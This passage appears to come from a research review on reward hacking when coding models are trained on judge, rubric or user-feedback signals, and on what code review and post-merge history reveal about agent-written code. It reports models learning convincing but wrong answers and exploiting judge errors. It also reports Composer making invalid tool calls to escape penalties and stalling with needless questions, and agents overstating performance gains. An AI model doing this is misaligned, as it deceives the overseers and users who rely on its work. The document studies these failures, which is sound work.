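A judge model is closer to a human reviewer than two easy tests are, because it reads the answer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on the verdicts of judges that had no reference answer.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems in a format that left little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. The model wrote four answers to each question and judged them itself, and training made the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones. After two rounds of 128 questions each, the judge accepted 94% of the answers to 1,319 unseen questions, up from 72%, but true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the correct one in a control experiment, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's pass rate hardly diverged from true accuracy.

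The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than before, and many were clearly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. They resemble the invoice cache more than Wen and colleagues' tangled programs do.

Other judges accepted these errors too, although the model had never trained on their verdicts. Qwen3-14B accepted 77% of the wrong answers after training, up from 57%. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, whose acceptance had to be unanimous, accepted 65%, up from 44%. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward instead, the model learned to write answers that all three judges accepted. The outcome varies between runs. With Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge, the judge's pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

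Zhou also derives a limit on how far a judge can overstate a model's accuracy. If p is again the share of correct answers, and t and f are the judge's true and false positive rates, its pass rate exceeds the true accuracy by:

pt + (1 − p)f − p = (1 − p)f − p(1 − t)

Because f can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − p. A judge can overstate accuracy by up to 80 points when 20% of answers are correct, but by at most 15 when 85% are. When Zhou let the models reason at length, their accuracy was between 76% and 88% before training, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. The gap can therefore grow largest on tasks that a model usually fails. Trainers can't avoid these tasks altogether, because a model learns little from easy ones.

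For code, Zhou tested selection instead of training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent contest problems and then judged them. Choosing its highest-rated program instead of a single attempt raised the share it approved from about 47% to 88%, but the share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Better judges do improve selection, as the R2E-Gym and SWE-RM results showed, so this result mainly applies to small judges without special training.

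The same programs provide some evidence that judges tend to make the same errors. Three judges individually accepted 45%, 60% and 26% of the wrong programs. If their errors were independent, all three would have accepted about 7% of these programs, but all three accepted 16%. Adding judges therefore removes fewer errors than it would if they erred independently.

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the model's. In mathematics, a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of the wrong answers, but it accepted only 1% when it had to write down its own answer first. In a variant, the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer and accepted only an exact match. When this variant was used as a training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

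The method depends on the judge being able to solve the task. On the contest problems, it reduced the overstatement of an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 to 23 points but slightly increased that of the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The method is also harder to apply to code. A judge that wrote its own invoice search would need to run both programs to compare them, and its judgement would then be execution feedback.

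### Rubrics during training

A rubric's specific items might leave less room for a merely convincing answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with rubrics on medical and science questions rather than code. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One judge supplied the reward, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results using the same rubrics.

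Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the rubric items that the training judge had newly begun to credit. They measured the share of these, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

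With the weaker judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was therefore false. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising at the end of training. The leaky-suite experiment showed no such growth in errors, but it counted every rewarded program, not just newly credited items.

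The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often, and all three could occur in code review. A judge might credit an item with several parts when only some were present, such as accepting that a cache "separates customers and clears old entries" because it separates customers. It might infer something that the answer never stated. Or it might accept something on the right topic that didn't meet the requirement, such as any mention of a customer ID. The proportions hardly changed during training. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, although the weaker one made about seven times as many.

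A stronger judge didn't fix omissions in the rubrics. After medical training with that judge, panel members using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much longer. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9% rewarded them for making true claims or leaving out unwanted content.

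Code rubrics may be less one-sided, since those in Agentic Rubrics also penalise weakened tests and sweeping edits. But it's easier to list what a change should contain than every way it could fail. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once. Their panel, like the training judges, consists of models, so it may make some of the same mistakes.

Two other papers look for ways to control the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores first rise together and then diverge. Its method removes a random subset of rubric items from the reward at each training step. Every attempt at a task is scored on the same remaining items, so the scores stay comparable. Dropping items makes it harder for the model to rely on one item that is easy to exploit, but it can't add a requirement that the rubric lacks. Removing 30% to 50%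 of the items worked best. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge so that they can see when a model begins to exploit them. A similar experiment for code could use a judge that systematically overlooks one kind of latent defect.

### Training on users' responses

Cursor trains its models on the responses of programmers who are using them for their own work. It first did this with Tab, a model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives an example in which the model receives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion. If a suggestion has a probability q of being accepted, the average reward for showing it is 0.75q − 0.25(1 − q) = q −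 0.25. The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

The real reward is more complicated, but it had the intended effect. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, assuming they typed about as much. Most of the benefit came from showing fewer bad suggestions.

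Composer, Cursor's coding agent for larger changes, is trained mainly in simulated coding sessions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the reward covers correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, with smaller rewards for coding style and communication. The model still picked up unwanted habits, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and Cursor sometimes added rewards to correct them.

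Cursor also trains Composer on live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer. They therefore release a version of the model, collect billions of tokens of interactions with it, and convert users' responses into rewards. They then update the model, check it on benchmarks, and release it if there are no serious regressions. The cycle takes about five hours.

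They compared a version of Composer 1.5 trained this way with the existing one by giving them to different users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

These changes suggest that users preferred the new version, but they are reported without margins of error, and none of the three measures directly shows whether the code was correct. A user may delete a correct edit after changing the design, or keep a faulty one until somebody notices the fault.

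Jackson and colleagues also describe two reward hacks. At first, they discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure then went unpunished. They fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Part of the reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply, and they changed the reward to stop the decline.

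They argue that models have a stronger incentive to hack the reward in live training but are more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas a real user is trying to get something done and will notice if the model hasn't done it. Each attempted hack therefore exposes a flaw in the training system. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

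The two examples only partly support this. Both hacks exploited the way Cursor turned responses into rewards, and neither involved persuading a user that faulty code was sound. The reward encouraged needless questions, which Cursor noticed by monitoring how often the model made edits. The examples show that a company can find and repair hacks that change visible behaviour, but they aren't evidence about edits that a user happily keeps.

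### After the user has moved on

The argument is strongest for faults that appear during the session. If an edit breaks the build or makes the program crash on the programmer's own data, the programmer will probably complain or undo the edit. That reaction includes execution feedback, because the programmer has usually run the code.

User feedback is a much weaker signal for latent defects. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually receives user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. The invoice cache would work well for that hour, and the programmer would see a faster search. Customer 42, whose responses don't train the model, would discover the privacy fault only after the change was in production. The memory fault might take days to cause a crash, and a different engineer might deal with it.

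Late feedback would also be hard to use. With a new version every five hours, a crash three days after an edit could arrive about 14 versions later. Jackson and colleagues prefer to train on responses to the current version, because older data makes training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Someone would also have to trace the crash to that edit among all the changes made since.

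Training on users' responses could even favour the faulty cache. The sound one needs extra lines to clear old entries, which a user might find unnecessary. If users kept the short version 90% of the time and the longer one 80%, a reward based on kept edits would push the model towards the short version, which fills up memory. No published experiment has measured whether users respond this way.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to improve as agents take on longer tasks. A user who returns after several hours will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. This would expose some faults that take longer to appear, but the user would still usually judge the code before it had spent much time in production.

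Cursor also relies on signals other than users' responses. For Composer 2.5, it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, some of them built from codebases with large test suites. It has also begun to sell Rollouts, a tool that monitors code changes in production. In *Bots for the last mile*, Lalkaka explains that Rollouts reads a proposed change and writes a plan for monitoring it. After release, it compares measurements such as response times with those from before the change. If something gets worse, it identifies the change that probably caused it. Lalkaka says that bad changes most often go unnoticed because nobody is measuring what went wrong.

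A tool like this could supply the missing feedback, because it links a fault in production to a particular change. Lalkaka presents it as a product for catching regressions and doesn't describe using its findings for training.

### An experiment on merge decisions

None of these studies trained a model on real merge decisions and then tracked how its code performed in use. Records of merged agent code can't be used to isolate the effect of such training, because the agents that wrote the code differ in far more than their training reward.

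Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks with the same computing time. They would reward one copy according to whether maintainers would merge its changes. People couldn't review every attempt, so a reward model would have to predict the maintainers' decisions, and researchers would update it regularly with new reviews. They would reward the other copy according to its results on thorough tests, including tests with several users and under sustained load.

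Both copies and the original model would then write changes for unfamiliar projects. Maintainers would decide which changes to merge without knowing which model wrote each one. The researchers would run all the changes, including the rejected ones, in copies of working services for several weeks, using recorded traffic. They would watch for crashes, growing memory use and data shown to the wrong person. They should also add faults to some of the test services to measure how many the monitoring misses.

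The most important results would be the share of approved changes that turn out to be faulty and the share of faulty changes that the maintainers approve. If both were higher for the merge-trained copy than for the original model, training for approval would have made defects more common in merged code and harder for reviewers to catch. If neither rose but the test-trained copy had fewer faults, approval would merely be a less effective training signal than tests. The researchers would need about 700 approved changes from each copy to distinguish reliably between fault rates of 10% and 15%.

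## What a reviewer can and cannot tell from a diff

An approval is evidence that a change works only if the reviewer could have noticed that it didn't. Whether the changed lines work often depends on other code, data and running conditions that the diff leaves out. The invoice cache depends on all of these:

| Missing from the diff | Why it matters for the invoice cache |
|---|---|
| Other callers | Repeated searches now return the same list, so a caller that deletes entries from it changes what the next caller gets. |
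| Real inputs | Customers see each other's invoices only if they search for the same text, and the diff doesn't show how often they do. |
| Load | Memory may fill in days or in years, depending on how many different searches arrive. |
| Concurrency | If two customers search for the same new text at once, one can get the other's invoices even though the cache had no answer stored. |
| Configuration | A nightly restart would empty the cache and hide the leak, while ten server processes would each fill their own copy. |
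| Stored data | The cached answers stay correct only because the archive never changes, and nothing in the code enforces that. |

A reviewer can see the missing customer ID in the diff and find the other callers by opening more files, but can't learn from reading the code how many different searches customers make in a day.

### What reviewers find

Most of what reviewers find concerns how easy the code is to understand and change. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. They counted as a defect anything the review team agreed fell short of good quality. About 75% of these defects did not affect the software's visible behavior.

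Review comments don't always lead to changes, so Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues studied the changes that programmers made during review (*Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, 2014). Among more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review code, they found only two that reviewed every change. They classified over 1,400 changes from those two and again found about three maintainability changes for every functional one. Edits to code comments alone made up 20% of the changes.

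Bird and Bacchelli's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* found that people at Microsoft review code mainly to find defects, but that reviews are less about defects than they expect.

These figures don't include the defects that reviewers miss. If a team tests its code before review, reviewers have fewer functional faults left to find. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an estimate that reviews catch 60% of all defects, but much of the older research was on formal inspections by a panel of experts, and a pull request usually gets a much lighter review.

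Reviewers' judgements also depend on things other than the code. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained known bugs. The researchers randomly labelled the author as junior or senior, and as having used AI or not. Engineers rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when its author was labelled senior, although the differences were small. The AI label had no detectable effect. Some engineers left no comments even on code with bugs, so the researchers began to require at least one.

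### Performance fixes by coding agents

Performance fixes are a good test of how informative a reviewer's approval is, because neither a diff nor an ordinary passing test shows whether a program has become faster. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,262 pull requests with such fixes in 582 public repositories. Copilot, Codex, Devin, Cursor, Claude Code and Jules wrote the fixes, the most common of which was adding a cache. By October 2025, 1,105 of the pull requests had closed, and 57% of those had been merged.

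Acceptance followed the agent's record in the repository:

| Same agent's earlier PRs in the repository | Share of fixes merged |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Some, but none merged | 31% |
| 1–4 merged | 51% |
| 5–19 merged | 58% |
| 20 or more merged | 70% |

How maintainers treated agents' pull requests in general also mattered. They merged 33% of the performance fixes in repositories where they had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests, and 84% in repositories where they had merged over 90%.

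Qi and colleagues detected no link between whether a fix was accepted and whether it included tests or measurements. Maintainers merged 55% of fixes that changed a test, 58% of those that didn't, and 51% of those with a performance test or benchmark. Rejected fixes included a reported measurement slightly more often than merged ones (20% against 15%), but the difference was not significant after accounting for the agent.

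An agent's good record of merged pull requests may be a sensible reason to trust it, but the record partly reflects people's habits. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests under their user's account, and that user merged 81% to 95% of the ones that were accepted. For these agents, a long record may mean only that one person usually accepts the agent's work.

The share of changed lines that were deletions did predict acceptance. It was 26% in the typical merged fix and 15% in the typical rejected one. Qi and colleagues also had a Claude Opus model choose between the fixes in 40 pairs, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. Given only the descriptions and diffs, it chose the merged fix in 33 pairs, and its explanations mentioned readability and whether the fix replaced code or added more. A diff seems to contain much of the information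 needed to predict approval, although the model may have been trained on some of these public pull requests.

### What happened when the researchers ran the fixes

Qi and colleagues then ran 30 of the merged fixes. They timed the old and new code on the same operation at three workload sizes, running each version 12 times per size. They counted a fix as delivering a speed-up if it was at least 5% faster at the largest size, the difference was statistically clear, and the result was consistent with any speed-up the pull request had claimed.

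By this standard, 18 of the 30 fixes improved speed as claimed, three improved it by less than claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or made the program slower. Only ten came with a specific figure for the speedup, and four of those reached it. The result could also depend on the workload. One fix replaced a simple scan with a binary search, which was 9% slower on four keys but 4.8 times faster on 600.

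To check whether the fixes had changed anything besides speed, the researchers generated tests for the changed lines and compared the outputs of the old and new code. In 14 of the 30 fixes, they found a change in behaviour that the description didn't mention. In ten of these, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs it was meant to handle. The binary search missed keys added in descending order. A rate limiter, which is supposed to block clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client through when more than 1,024 clients were active. The tests submitted with the fixes included none of these inputs.

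Those tests were also poor evidence of a speed-up. A test of the speed-up should fail on the old code, but only two of the 30 fixes had a test that failed there because the old code lacked the speed-up. Of the 28 fixes whose tests would run on the old code, 17 had tests that passed on it, as ordinary functional tests should, since a performance fix isn't meant to change the output. In another pull request, Copilot added a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that had taken about 0.04 milliseconds before the fix.

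The researchers also tried 30 rejected fixes that came with a reported measurement, and managed to run 23. They counted a claim as holding if the fix achieved at least half of the claimed improvement, or a 1.2-fold speed-up if the claim included no number. Six claims held, four held partly and 13 failed. One fix was said to make a function two to seven times faster but made it slower at every size tested. A new cache in an animation tool made a benchmark 57 times slower.

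Many of these rejections were therefore probably right, but the records rarely show why maintainers made them. Of all 480 rejections, 61% had no stated reason, and a reviewer asked for a measurement in only 3%.

Qi and colleagues warn against comparing the 18 of 30 with the 6 of 23. They ran the 23 rejected fixes only three times per version and judged them by a different rule. For 16 of the 23, the AI agent that carried out the runs had to construct a workload, which may not have resembled the one the fix's author had in mind.

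Nine failures in 30 is also not a reliable estimate of the failure rate for merged fixes in general. The researchers chose fixes that were easy to build and run in isolation, which favoured small changes whose gains easily disappear. Even if the sample had been random, nine failures in 30 would be consistent with a failure rate from about 17% to 48%. The researchers also tested no human-written fixes for comparison, and people make similar mistakes. In an earlier study they cite, 16% of 98 JavaScript optimisations slowed the program on at least one JavaScript engine. The agents date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. These doubts apply less to the changes in behaviour, because the researchers recorded the inputs that reveal those changes.

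### How much review agents' changes receive

Many pull requests by AI agents receive no visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of them in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. It found no recorded review for 61.4%, some human participation in only 15.9%, and review by AI agents alone for the rest.

This doesn't show that people neglect agents' work in particular. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, people participated in almost equal shares of each, 30.1% and 30.8%. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. A maintainer can also read a change carefully and merge it without commenting, and the records would look the same as if nobody had reviewed it.

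Some pull requests are merged so quickly that reviewers have little time to read the diff, even if they leave no comments. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared performance pull requests by agents and people. The median time to merge was 0.03 hours, or just under two minutes, for agents and 2.65 hours for people. Agents also described some validation of the claimed gain less often than people did (45.7% against 63.6%). Of the agent pull requests that described validation, 25% gave benchmark results, compared with 49% for people, and most relied on reasoning about the code.

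The two-minute median may understate review time, because a person may read an agent's code before opening the pull request. The figure also depends on which fixes and agents a study includes. In Qi and colleagues' set, the median for merged fixes was 1.2 hours. But they also describe a quick merge that let through a fault visible in the diff. The owner of an audio library merged a 19-line Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was meant to reuse stored frequency data, but it checked a new field that it never filled in, so the program still recalculated the data every time.

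Human attention per line also seems to be falling. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories for AI research and development. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% for the others. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. People may be reviewing a smaller share of the code while spending longer on the parts they discuss.

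Identical changes can also have different outcomes. In the crewAI project, Devin proposed deleting two lines, saying they duplicated some results. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change after seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

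### What review adds

Defenders of review can reply that these studies judge it mainly by what machines can measure, which leaves out wrong intent and the extra work that poor design causes later. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite two experiments that each compared two systems with the same functions but different structures. Making changes and fixing errors took 28% to 36% longer in the worse-structured system. Tests can't detect this extra work, and maintainability was one of the reasons maintainers in the March 2026 study rejected patches that had passed the tests.

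Some rejections that Qi and colleagues describe show how valuable a good reviewer can be. Copilot wrote a 140-line caching service for the program GitButler, with a test showing that it avoided a repeated call. The maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes because the project already had a way to cache that data. In another project, Copilot reported cutting a module's loading time from about 170 to 13 milliseconds by postponing some imports until the first "INIT" command. The maintainer replied that "there is always an INIT", so every session would still have to load those imports, and the saving was of little use even if the measurement was accurate.

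Reviewers can also ask for evidence. When Copilot added a cache to a graphics program, a reviewer asked what the cache would save in practice. Copilot replied that the gains were much smaller than it had first said, and the pull request was closed the same day.

The GitButler and "INIT" decisions relied on knowledge that wasn't in the diff. They are better evidence for review by people who know the project than for reading diffs in isolation. A reward model that predicts approval from diffs, or an LLM critic that saw only the diff, would lack that knowledge.

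Reviewers report being more demanding of agents' work than of people's. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. If they couldn't verify part of a change in time, 43.9% would block the change if AI had written it, compared with 19.4% if a human had. Respondents also chose what most often satisfies them that they have checked enough. For AI-written changes, 55.2% chose their own reasoning through the critical cases and 23.8% chose tests of the risky behaviour. For human-written changes, 28.5% chose reasoning and 41.0% chose tests.

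Many reviewers rely more on reading the code because they distrust agents' tests, although they also say they run code and inspect tests more often. These answers come from a questionnaire, and they fit poorly with the many pull requests that people merge without comment. The respondents may be unusually careful, or they may have described what they would do with more time.

### What should accompany a diff

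Approval is informative only if reviewers approve working changes much more often than faulty ones. Suppose 70 of 100 changes work, and reviewers approve 90% of the working changes and 80% of the faulty ones. They approve 63 working changes and 24 faulty ones, so about 28% of approved changes are faulty, barely below the 30% before review. If better evidence led reviewers to approve only 20% of the faulty changes, 6 of the 69 approved changes would be faulty, or about 9%.

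The failures in Qi and colleagues' re-runs suggest what that evidence should include:

- a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, for the specific improvement claimed
- time and memory measurements at several realistic workloads, with instructions for repeating them
- a comparison of old and new outputs on many inputs, with every difference explained
- a list of affected callers and of assumptions about configuration, simultaneous use and stored data

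Someone other than the agent that wrote the change should choose the inputs and check the results, so that the agent's oversights don't affect the evidence. This needn't take long for small changes. Qi and colleagues limited each re-run of a rejected fix to 30 minutes.

Reviewers don't necessarily ask for this kind of evidence. When Rahman and colleagues asked which two items would most help them review an AI-written change, 47.7% chose a clear statement of its purpose and constraints, 35.6% a summary of which parts AI had generated, and 33.9% a statement that someone could explain and maintain the change. Having such a person makes it easier to get a fault fixed, but doesn't show whether the change has one. Only 21.8% chose benchmarks or other measurements.

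Rahman and colleagues propose a controlled study of whether packages of evidence improve reviewers' decisions. It could use a mix of sound changes and faulty ones, with the faults already established by running the code. One group of reviewers would see only the diff, a second would also see the agent's description and tests, and a third would see the diff with independently checked evidence. The researchers would record how often each group approved sound and faulty changes, and how long the reviews took.

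Around 100 independent judgements of faulty changes per group would be enough to distinguish a 60% approval rate from a 40% one, though the study would need more if each reviewer judged several changes. Some changes should have faults that the evidence doesn't cover, such as a memory leak in a change whose package contains only timings. If the third group approved those changes more often than the group that saw only the diff, the evidence would be giving reviewers false confidence.

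## What happens to agent-written code after it is merged

After maintainers merge a change, the project's history records whether people later fix it, revert it (undo the whole change), rewrite parts of it or leave it alone. Researchers used these records in 2026 to compare agents' code with people's, and their results conflict. In some studies agents' code needs more fixes, in others it lasts longer, and for some agents there is no clear difference. None of these researchers ran the code, unlike those who re-ran merged performance fixes, so they measured how people reacted to faults rather than the faults themselves.

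All but one of the studies draw on AIDev, a public collection of 932,791 pull requests that Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code opened on GitHub up to August 2025. The samples in these studies overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. The agents are more than a year old, and models have improved greatly since.

### Follow-up fixes

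Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged agent PRs in 891 popular repositories and looked for later PRs that repaired them. A candidate had to arrive within 30 days, be labelled as a fix and edit at least one of the same files. Two of the researchers checked whether a sample of candidates repaired the agent PRs, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the rest. Of the 4,505 agent PRs with a full 30 days of later history, 22.9% had a candidate but only 4.5% had a verified fix, because most candidates repaired something else.

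Over the shorter period covered by the data on human PRs, 3.68% of agents' merged PRs and 2.34% of people's had a verified fix. Within the same repositories, an agent's PR had 1.62 times the odds of needing one (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Because fixes are rare, this is almost the same as the ratio of the two rates, 1.59. Half of the fixes that came within 30 days came in the first week.

These rates are minimums, and they undercount latent defects the most. For example, a fix would not count if the invoice cache didn't fill the server's memory until day 40, or if an engineer stopped the leak by editing a different file. Somebody also has to notice a fault before fixing it, so closely watched code can have more fixes without having more faults.

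Within a repository, an agent PR with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a verified fix. PRs with more review activity also needed more fixes. This suggests that many commits and heavy review before a merge are warning signs. It doesn't show that review is useless, because difficult changes probably take more attempts and attract more discussion.

### Reverts

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for reverts in the 90 days after 26,283 merges:

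| Author | Merged PRs | Reverted | Odds compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% | – |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 |

Only the differences for Codex and Devin were statistically significant. The sample had just 267 PRs from Claude Code, so its true odds could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.36 times the human odds.

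Even the significant differences are hard to interpret because of how Kraishan identified reverts. He searched the later commits to each PR's most-changed file for messages that looked like reverts, but such a commit may have undone somebody else's change to the same file. The human revert rate of 11.5% is nearly five times the 2.34% of human PRs with a verified fix, and the longer period probably doesn't explain all of that gap. Some of the table may therefore reflect how often the files were changed.

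The comparison also mixes projects. The human PRs came from 810 repositories, but about 71% of the agent PRs in the full sample came from other repositories. Codex may have a low rate because its users work on quieter projects or give it safer tasks. Kraishan warns that agents were not randomly assigned to tasks.

Differences in PR size alone could produce nearly all of Claude Code's apparent advantage on another of Kraishan's measures, which counts later commits to the most-changed file for every 100 lines in the original PR. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but the typical Claude Code PR changed 495 lines and the typical human one 52. Three later commits would give a score of 0.6 for a PR of the first size and 5.8 for one of the second.

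### How long lines last

Other researchers follow each added line until somebody changes or deletes it. They usually report a *hazard ratio*, which compares how likely agent and human lines that are still unchanged are to be altered at any given moment. If 10 in 1,000 unchanged human lines are altered on some day, a hazard ratio of 1.5 means that 15 in 1,000 unchanged agent lines are altered that day.

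The two most widely quoted results come from *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), which tracked every line added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. The repositories were drawn from a different source than AIDev. Within each repository, the hazard ratio for agents' lines relative to people's was 1.11 for changes of any kind (95% interval 0.85 to 1.45), so the study detected no difference. For corrective changes, which are bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, the ratio was 1.49 (1.05 to 2.12). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

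In the raw counts, 75.8% of the agents' lines survived, compared with 65.6% of human-written lines. But the agents' lines were newer on average, so there had been less time to change them. The raw counts also combine projects that rewrite their code at very different speeds.

Xia and Miller tested six project characteristics that might explain why agents' lines lasted less well in some projects than in others. Only the share of PRs merged without review had a significant link. Each additional 10 percentage points was associated with a hazard ratio about 6% higher. This fits the idea that review catches problems, but the result was only just significant, the six characteristics together explained 6% of the variation, and the measure counts any change to a line, including changes made to add features.

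### One agent, several verdicts

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how far such results depend on the method. They took 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged PRs had added to 215 repositories and analysed them in 88 ways, each of which a careful researcher might have chosen. For Devin, the estimate moved from one side of 1 to the other:

| How the analysis treats Devin's code | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
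|---|---|---|
| Each line counts once | 0.90 | 0.43–1.89 |
| Each PR counts once | 1.19 | 0.91–1.55 |
| Each block of added lines counts once | 1.56 | 1.07–2.28 |
| Each line counts once, largest PR left out | 1.42 | 0.87–2.34 |
| Each line counts once, only PRs with at least eight months of later history | 1.70 | 1.00–2.90 |
| Each line counts once, compared only within repositories | 1.06 | 0.41–2.08 |

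A single PR causes much of this shift. It added 36,537 lines to the pdfme project, which is 41.7% of all the lines from Devin, and people later changed only 4.8% of them. With this PR included, 21.5% of Devin's lines changed during the study, compared with 25.0% of people's. Without it, about a third of Devin's lines changed. Counting each PR once reduces this PR's influence, because it then counts the same as a two-line correction.

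The eight-month rule changed the result because it excluded some PRs, not because it added months of history, so the change isn't evidence that Devin's code deteriorates with age. The rule removes every PR merged too late to have eight months of history, including the one in pdfme. When Rahman and colleagues removed the same PRs but followed the rest for only five months, the ratio was 1.72, almost the same as with the longer period.

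How uncertainty is calculated matters just as much. One commit can alter hundreds of lines, so lines in the same repository aren't independent evidence. When the researchers treated them as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories found that people changed Devin's code significantly sooner than human code. When they accounted for this dependence, only three did, no more than when they randomly shuffled the labels for who wrote the code. Only 31 repositories contained both Devin's and people's code. Within those, the study could reliably detect only differences of about threefold or more, so finding no difference there is weak evidence that none exists.

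The results for the other four agents were more consistent. The estimated ratio was below 1 in 42 of 44 analyses, meaning that their lines lasted longer than people's. Most of this difference came from Copilot, which had a ratio of 0.65 within repositories. *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier study by the same team, found a ratio of 0.83 for all agents' lines together when each PR counted once, but no significant difference when each line counted once.

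Code that survives isn't necessarily good. People may leave a line alone because it works, because nobody uses it, or because nobody has noticed the fault. The faulty invoice cache would count as surviving code until a customer complained. Averages also obscure large differences between projects. In one repository, people changed 17.2% of the supervised agents' lines and 93.2% of human lines, while in another they changed 73.3% and 1.3%, respectively.

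### Which changes count as fixes

Rahman and colleagues also applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data. They too found no significant difference in overall changes, with a hazard ratio of 0.92. For corrective changes, the ratio was 0.68 when they identified fixes mainly by keywords in commit messages and 1.37 when they used labels from language models, but neither ratio was significant.

Keyword rules can mistake a style change for a bug fix. One commit, whose message begins "fix: update PHP SDK code style", reformatted 128 lines that Devin had written. The rules count all 128 as needing a bug fix, although nothing was wrong with their behaviour. On 618 commits that a person had labelled, the rules scored 0.38 for agreement with the labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while the language models scored about 0.7.

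The re-run doesn't overturn the 1.49. Xia and Miller used better rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and their labels had an agreement score of 0.94 on a sample of 100 commits. Their projects and dates also differed. But the re-run shows that a result of this size can reverse when the labels change.

After correcting for classification errors, Rahman and colleagues estimated that fixes made up about a quarter of later changes to agents' code and to people's code. This is a share of changes, whereas the 1.49 figure compares how fast fixes reach lines of code, so the two measures could differ even in the same project. For example, if people change one group's code half as often as the other's, an equal share of fixes means half as many fixes.

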